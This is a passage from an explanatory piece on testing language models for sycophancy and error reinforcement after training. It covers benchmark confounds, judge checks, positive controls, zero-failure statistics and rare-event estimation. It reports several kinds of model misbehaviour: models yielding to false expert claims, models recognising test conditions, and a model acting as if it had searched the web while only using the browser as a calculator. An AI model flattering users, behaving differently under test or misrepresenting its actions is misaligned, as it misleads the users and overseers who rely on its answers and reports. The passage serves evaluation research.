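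In *PARROT*, Celebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni (2025) asked 22 models 1,302 multiple-choice questions in two such versions, one of which included a false claim from a supposed expert. The claim cut GPT-4's accuracy from 72% to 18%. GPT-4 adopted the expert's wrong answer in 80% of cases, while GPT-5 did so in 4%.

The test should also include correct suggestions, because a model that ignores its users would get a perfect score if every suggestion were wrong. Sinha's *SycoBench-600* therefore measures whether a model accepts correct suggestions while resisting incorrect ones.

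A test needs to ask each question several times. If a model gives way in 20% of attempts, its most likely reply is still to hold firm, so a test that records only that reply will measure a rate of 0%. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* makes this point and samples 20 replies per question.

If the user objects only after the model has answered correctly, training can change which questions are included in the test. A better model may answer more hard questions correctly but be less sure of those answers, and so give in more often simply because the test now includes those questions. Comparing the model before and after training only on questions it first answered correctly both times avoids this problem.

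### Testing for error reinforcement

To test for error reinforcement, a researcher can use the comparison proposed earlier for majority-vote training and measure how often the model gives its original wrong answer, and how often the correct one, before and after training. Some of the wrong answers will have been the most common only by chance, so the researcher should use half of the initial samples to choose the questions and the other half to measure how often the model gave each answer before training. A control model trained with random rewards helps show whether the labels caused any increase in the wrong answers.

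Confidence has to be measured separately. Celebi and colleagues measure it by the probabilities a model assigns to the answer options. In GPT-4, the false expert claim lowered the probability of the correct answer by 0.51 on average and raised that of the claimed answer by 0.69. They measured a user's influence within one conversation, but taking the same measurement before and after training would show whether a model had become more confident in its mistakes.

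### The SycEval audit

Prompts that seem matched can easily differ in more than the trigger. In SycEval, the benchmark that Yang and colleagues used to measure whether models yield to pushback, a scripted user objects either before or after the model answers. On mathematics problems, the SycEval paper reported sycophancy in 61.75% of cases when the objection came before the answer and 56.52% when it came after, and attributed the gap to timing.

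The September 2026 audit in *Are You Sure You're Sure?* found a second difference between the two conditions. An objection that comes first has to name the answer the user prefers. At the two mildest of SycEval's four levels of force, an objection that comes afterwards says only that the model is wrong. The auditors therefore wrote the missing version, in which the user objects afterwards and names an answer. This let them separate the two effects, shown here in percentage points:

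| Model and type of question | Effect of naming an answer | Effect of objecting first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, multiple choice | +45.7 | −14.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, multiple choice | +48.9 | −33.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, multiple choice | +14.1 | +20.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, free-form | +26.8 | −14.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, free-form | +15.1 | +5.7 (not significant) |

Once both objections named an answer, objecting first made the model follow the user less in three of the five comparisons, the opposite of SycEval's result.

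These figures count every reply that matches the user's answer, whether or not that answer is right. On multiple-choice questions that Qwen3-4B had first answered correctly, it switched to the wrong answer in 2.0% of attempts when the user named no answer and 1.0% when the user named the wrong one. On questions it had first got wrong, naming the correct answer raised its rate of switching to it from 13.8% to 42.4%. Nearly all of the effect of naming an answer in this model therefore came from it accepting corrections more often, which is not a fault. The auditors recommend reporting switches to correct answers separately from switches to wrong ones.

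The audit's other confound is the position of the instruction that tells the model how to format its answer. Moving this instruction from the objection to the original question raised the rate of giving way by 19.0 points in Qwen2.5-3B and lowered it by 7.8 points in Qwen3-4B, on the same 36 questions. Because the wording also differed slightly between the two positions, the auditors repeated the comparison with free-form questions, moving one sentence without changing it. This lowered Llama-3.1-8B's rate by 5.1 points and made no meaningful difference to Qwen3-4B's.

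The audit covers three small models and one benchmark, and its results are consistent with models giving way under pressure. In a comparison before and after training, a flaw that affects both versions equally would cancel out. The position effect may not cancel, because it differs between models and so could differ between checkpoints. A researcher can check this by running the test once with the instruction in each position.

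### Tests that disagree and unchecked judges

Even well-matched prompts measure only one form of sycophancy. Tim Duffy's *Syco-bench* has four tests, which measure whether a model sides with the user against a friend, copies the user's position, favours ideas attributed to the user, and plays along with delusions. Duffy describes the relationships between the four scores as "generally weak", and Celebi and colleagues report correlations below 0.3. At 0.3, one score accounts for only 9% of the variation in another. Duffy suggests that the tests may capture separate aspects of sycophancy, or that some of them may not measure it well.

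Training can therefore improve one score and worsen another, as it did in Yang and colleagues' three tests. In *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026), O'Brien, Seto and colleagues adjusted about 3% of the neurons in certain layers of Gemma-2-9B to make it less sycophantic. The model then chose the user's view less often on language research (down from 98.6% to 83.4%) and philosophy (98.7% to 60.8%), but more often on politics (up from 74.2% to 86.1%). The average of the three rates fell by 13.7 percentage points. The paper's text describes a decrease on all three, but its table shows the rise on politics.

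Most tests of open-ended replies use another language model as judge. In *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) reviewed five common approaches to measuring sycophancy and found that none of the studies checked whether people perceive the replies as sycophantic. They also point out that asking "Are you sure?" doesn't separate sycophancy from general instability, and that tests giving the user a personal background may count reasonable personalisation as sycophancy.

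A judge's mistakes can distort both the measured rate of sycophancy and the measured change between models. Suppose the judge catches 80% of sycophantic replies and wrongly flags 5% of the others. If the true rate rises from 5% to 8%, the measured rate rises from 8.75% to 11%, so the test overstates both rates and understates the increase. The judge can also wrongly flag one model's replies more often than the other's. If training makes replies friendlier and the judge mistakes friendliness for flattery, the measured rate will rise even if sycophancy hasn't changed.

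Researchers can check a judge by having people label a sample of replies without seeing its verdicts. In the SycEval audit, four people did this for 48 replies. The judge's agreement with the majority was 0.70 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with an average of 0.63 between pairs of people. The judge therefore agreed with the majority about as well as the people agreed with one another, though the sample was small.

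### Positive controls

A test may find no sycophancy because the model isn't sycophantic or because the test can't detect sycophancy. Researchers can tell these apart with a positive control, a model known to be sycophantic. They run the entire test on it, including the prompts and the judge, and use the share of runs that detect sycophancy to estimate the test's sensitivity. If nobody has done this, the sensitivity could be close to zero, in which case a sycophantic model would pass almost as often as one that isn't.

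The simplest positive control is a model instructed to be sycophantic. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026) used models told either to agree with and flatter the user or to challenge them. Across three studies, 877 people rated conversations with chatbots, and the researchers used the ratings to build an eight-item scale covering uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. The flattering models scored higher on all three dimensions, whether the raters were people or language models. Because the scale is based on people's ratings, it also partly answers the objection that sycophancy tests ignore human perception.

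Researchers can also train the fault into a model. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) trained a model only on conversations in which the user gives a correct answer and the model confirms it, then counted the model as sycophantic if it also confirmed wrong answers. Such a control may resemble a real training failure more closely than a model instructed to flatter does.

A model that blatantly flatters everyone is easy to detect, however. The public tests that missed the targeted manipulation of vulnerable users might well have caught such a model. The control should have the fault in about the form and strength that the researcher wants to rule out.

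A useful test must also pass models without the fault. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares two procedures that both catch a faulty model 90% of the time. The first wrongly flags an acceptable model 10% of the time, so a single clean result divides the odds of the fault by 9. The second does so 85% of the time, so five independent clean results divide the odds by only 7.6. Kaur notes that AI laboratories routinely build models suitable as positive controls but almost never report how often their tests catch these models.

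### No failures in 500 trials

Suppose a sensitive test finds no failures in 500 trials. If the true failure rate is *r*, the probability of this result is (1 − *r*)⁵⁰⁰. Setting that probability to 5% and solving for *r* gives the 95% upper limit:

*r* = 1 − 0.05^(1/500) ≈ 0.6%

When a test produces no failures, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives an approximate upper limit on the model's failure rate. This is known as the rule of three. A model that fails more often than this limit would have produced at least one failure in more than 95% of such tests. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand for the warning that seeing no events doesn't mean there is no risk.

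A limit of 0.6% still allows 6,000 failures in a million conversations. Lower limits need many more trials, as the last column, which uses Kaur's figures, shows:

| Failure rate | Chance that a model with this rate passes 500 trials | Clean trials needed for a 95% upper limit at this rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.7% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 61% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 299,572 |

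A clean result from 500 trials is therefore strong evidence against a failure rate of 1 in 100 and almost no evidence against a rate of 1 in 10,000. Kaur emphasises both points and argues that critics who dismiss safety benchmarks altogether overlook how much these tests can show about common faults.

The limit also assumes that the judge catches every failure. If it catches only 60% of them, the upper limit on the true failure rate after 500 clean trials is about 1%.

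### Showing that training did not increase a fault

The no-increase claim compares two rates, which usually takes more data. Suppose sycophancy rises from 5% to 8% of relevant prompts. For an 80% chance of detecting the rise with a two-sided test at the 5% level, the number of prompts per model is approximately

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.08 × 0.92) ÷ (0.08 − 0.05)² ≈ 1,055

If only 2% of the items in a general test suite are relevant, the suite needs about 53,000 items to include 1,060 relevant ones. A suite of 1,000 items would include 20, and the expected number of failures among them would rise only from 1 to 1.6.

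This calculation treats the two models' answers as unrelated. If both models answer the same prompts, a paired test can use the prompts on which the outcome changed, and it may need far fewer prompts in total. For example, if training causes new failures on 4% of prompts and removes old ones on 1%, about 430 prompts are enough.

A non-inferiority test can establish that a failure has not increased, whereas a non-significant difference does not. Before running the test, the researcher fixes a margin, which is the largest acceptable increase. The researcher may claim no unacceptable increase only if the upper confidence limit for the increase is below that margin.

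Suppose the margin is 2 points and both models fail on exactly 5% of prompts. The observed increase is zero, and its one-sided 95% upper limit with *n* prompts per model is

1.645 × √(2 × 0.05 × 0.95 ÷ *n*)

With 500 prompts per model, the limit is 2.3 points, so the test cannot show non-inferiority even though the observed rates are equal. With 1,000 prompts, the limit is 1.6 points and the test narrowly succeeds. It would still succeed with 50 failures before training and 53 after, but not with 54 after. If both models really have the same 5% failure rate, a test of this size will still fail by chance about a third of the time. An 80% chance of success requires about 1,470 prompts per model.

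The choice of margin matters as much as the sample size. A margin of 2 points allows a rise from 5% to almost 7%, or nearly 40% more failures. Fixing the margin in advance stops a developer from choosing one that the results happen to satisfy. The SycEval auditors fixed theirs in advance for an equivalence test, a related method that sets a limit in both directions. They used the test to support their finding that moving the instruction made no meaningful difference to Qwen3-4B on free-form questions.

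### Dependent and unrepresentative trials

All of these calculations assume that the trials are independent and represent the situations the claim is about. Test authors often write many prompts from a few templates, and a model that handles one version well will probably handle the others well too. A standard correction divides the number of prompts by

1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

where *m* is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between results from the same template. For 500 prompts from 20 templates, with a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The test then carries about as much information as 147 independent prompts, and the upper limit after a clean result grows from 0.6% to about 2%. Kaur cautions that this is only an approximation and recommends modelling the correlation directly.

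Repeated replies to the same prompt cause a similar problem. Kaur's example is the Claude 2 model card, where Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported harmful responses on 4 of the prompts. This gives a failure rate for prompts, but not for the 1,640 responses, because the card doesn't include the number of harmful responses.

It is harder to make the test prompts representative of real use. Kaur compared the prompts in two common safety benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were about three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. A benchmark of attacks may still resemble real attacks, but Kaur could not check this. Without some reason to connect the test prompts to real use, no number of clean trials limits the failure rate in deployment.

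Models may also behave differently when they can recognise a test. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, had GPT-5.2 classify its own transcripts as tests or real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. If a model can recognise a test, there is one less reason to expect the same behaviour in deployment, though recognition does not prove that the model behaves better when tested.

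Deployment also changes. One person may have hundreds of related conversations, and a new feature can attract different users. Williams and colleagues found that the rates of the misbehaviours they tracked typically varied more within one model's lifetime than between successive models, though changes to system prompts may explain some of this.

### Estimating rare failures

Even very rare faults matter when a model is used at large scale. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that behaviour nobody saw during development is likely to become prominent in use. Developers can search for such behaviour with prompts chosen to provoke it, but *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that finding one failure is different from estimating its probability. Because the search favours prompts that cause failures, its success rate is a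 poor guide to how often failures occur in ordinary use.

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI tried to use real conversations to predict how often an unreleased model would misbehave after release. They cut each conversation off after a user's message, had the model write the next reply, and used a grader to count 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They then compared the predicted rates with those after release. For kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 92% of cases, compared with 54% for OpenAI's tests with deliberately difficult prompts. The comparison covers only the kinds that both methods could predict. The result suggests that a targeted test that is good at provoking a fault can still be a poor guide to how the fault's frequency will change in use.

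The simulation's forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same. The worst forecast was for how often a model would use the web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for information. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute this mainly to differences between the simulated and real environments. They also acknowledge that a simulation of a million conversations would probably miss a failure that occurs once in 10 million.

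Two other methods are meant to go beyond the number of trials a developer can run. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability that each test query produces the behaviour. They then measure how the highest of these probabilities grow as the number of queries increases, and extrapolate to up to 1,000 times more queries than they tested.

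*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) instead breaks a rare event into a series of less rare ones. Its program scores each reply for severity, keeps the prompts with the worst replies, generates variations whose replies are at least as bad, and repeats. If it keeps the worst tenth in each of three rounds, and 20% of the final replies reach the severity of interest, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 1 in 5,000.

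The method produced estimates with as few as 200 evaluations, whereas a researcher sampling directly would need about 5,000 replies to expect one such failure. But Eshra and colleagues applied it to excessively long and repetitive replies, using artificial prompts, and they warn that the results do not estimate rates in real use. To apply it to sycophancy, a researcher would need realistic prompts and a score that distinguishes degrees of sycophancy.

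### How much testing a claim needs

Nobody can test for every fault, but a developer only needs to test for the faults its claim covers. To claim that training did not make a model abandon correct answers more often under pushback, a developer needs one sound test of that behaviour, with a margin fixed in advance. To claim that training did not increase sycophancy, the developer also needs tests of opinions, flattery and personal advice, because the scores correlate too weakly for one to substitute for the others.

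Broader claims also need larger tests. If a developer runs four independent non-inferiority tests, each with an 80% chance of success when nothing has got worse, all four will succeed only 41% of the time.

Developers can audit a large random sample of replies to partly cover faults that nobody has listed. Williams and colleagues planned such an audit of about 700,000 replies from real use of GPT-5.4. They assumed that at most ten new kinds of misbehaviour existed and that the audit would detect any kind that appeared at least ten times. On these assumptions, finding nothing new rules out, with 95% confidence, any new kind of misbehaviour that occurs in more than about 1 in 35,000 replies. They found none, but it is a strong assumption that the audit would detect every kind that appeared at least ten times. The direct evidence for it comes from a single, fairly common behaviour, the calculator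 habit, which a retrospective audit of simulated conversations detected.

Developers can use the training method to decide which faults to test for first. Sycophancy is an obvious candidate when rewards come from user ratings, as is error reinforcement when labels come from majority vote. A developer who can't run those tests can still report the higher average score and state plainly that the fault wasn't measured.
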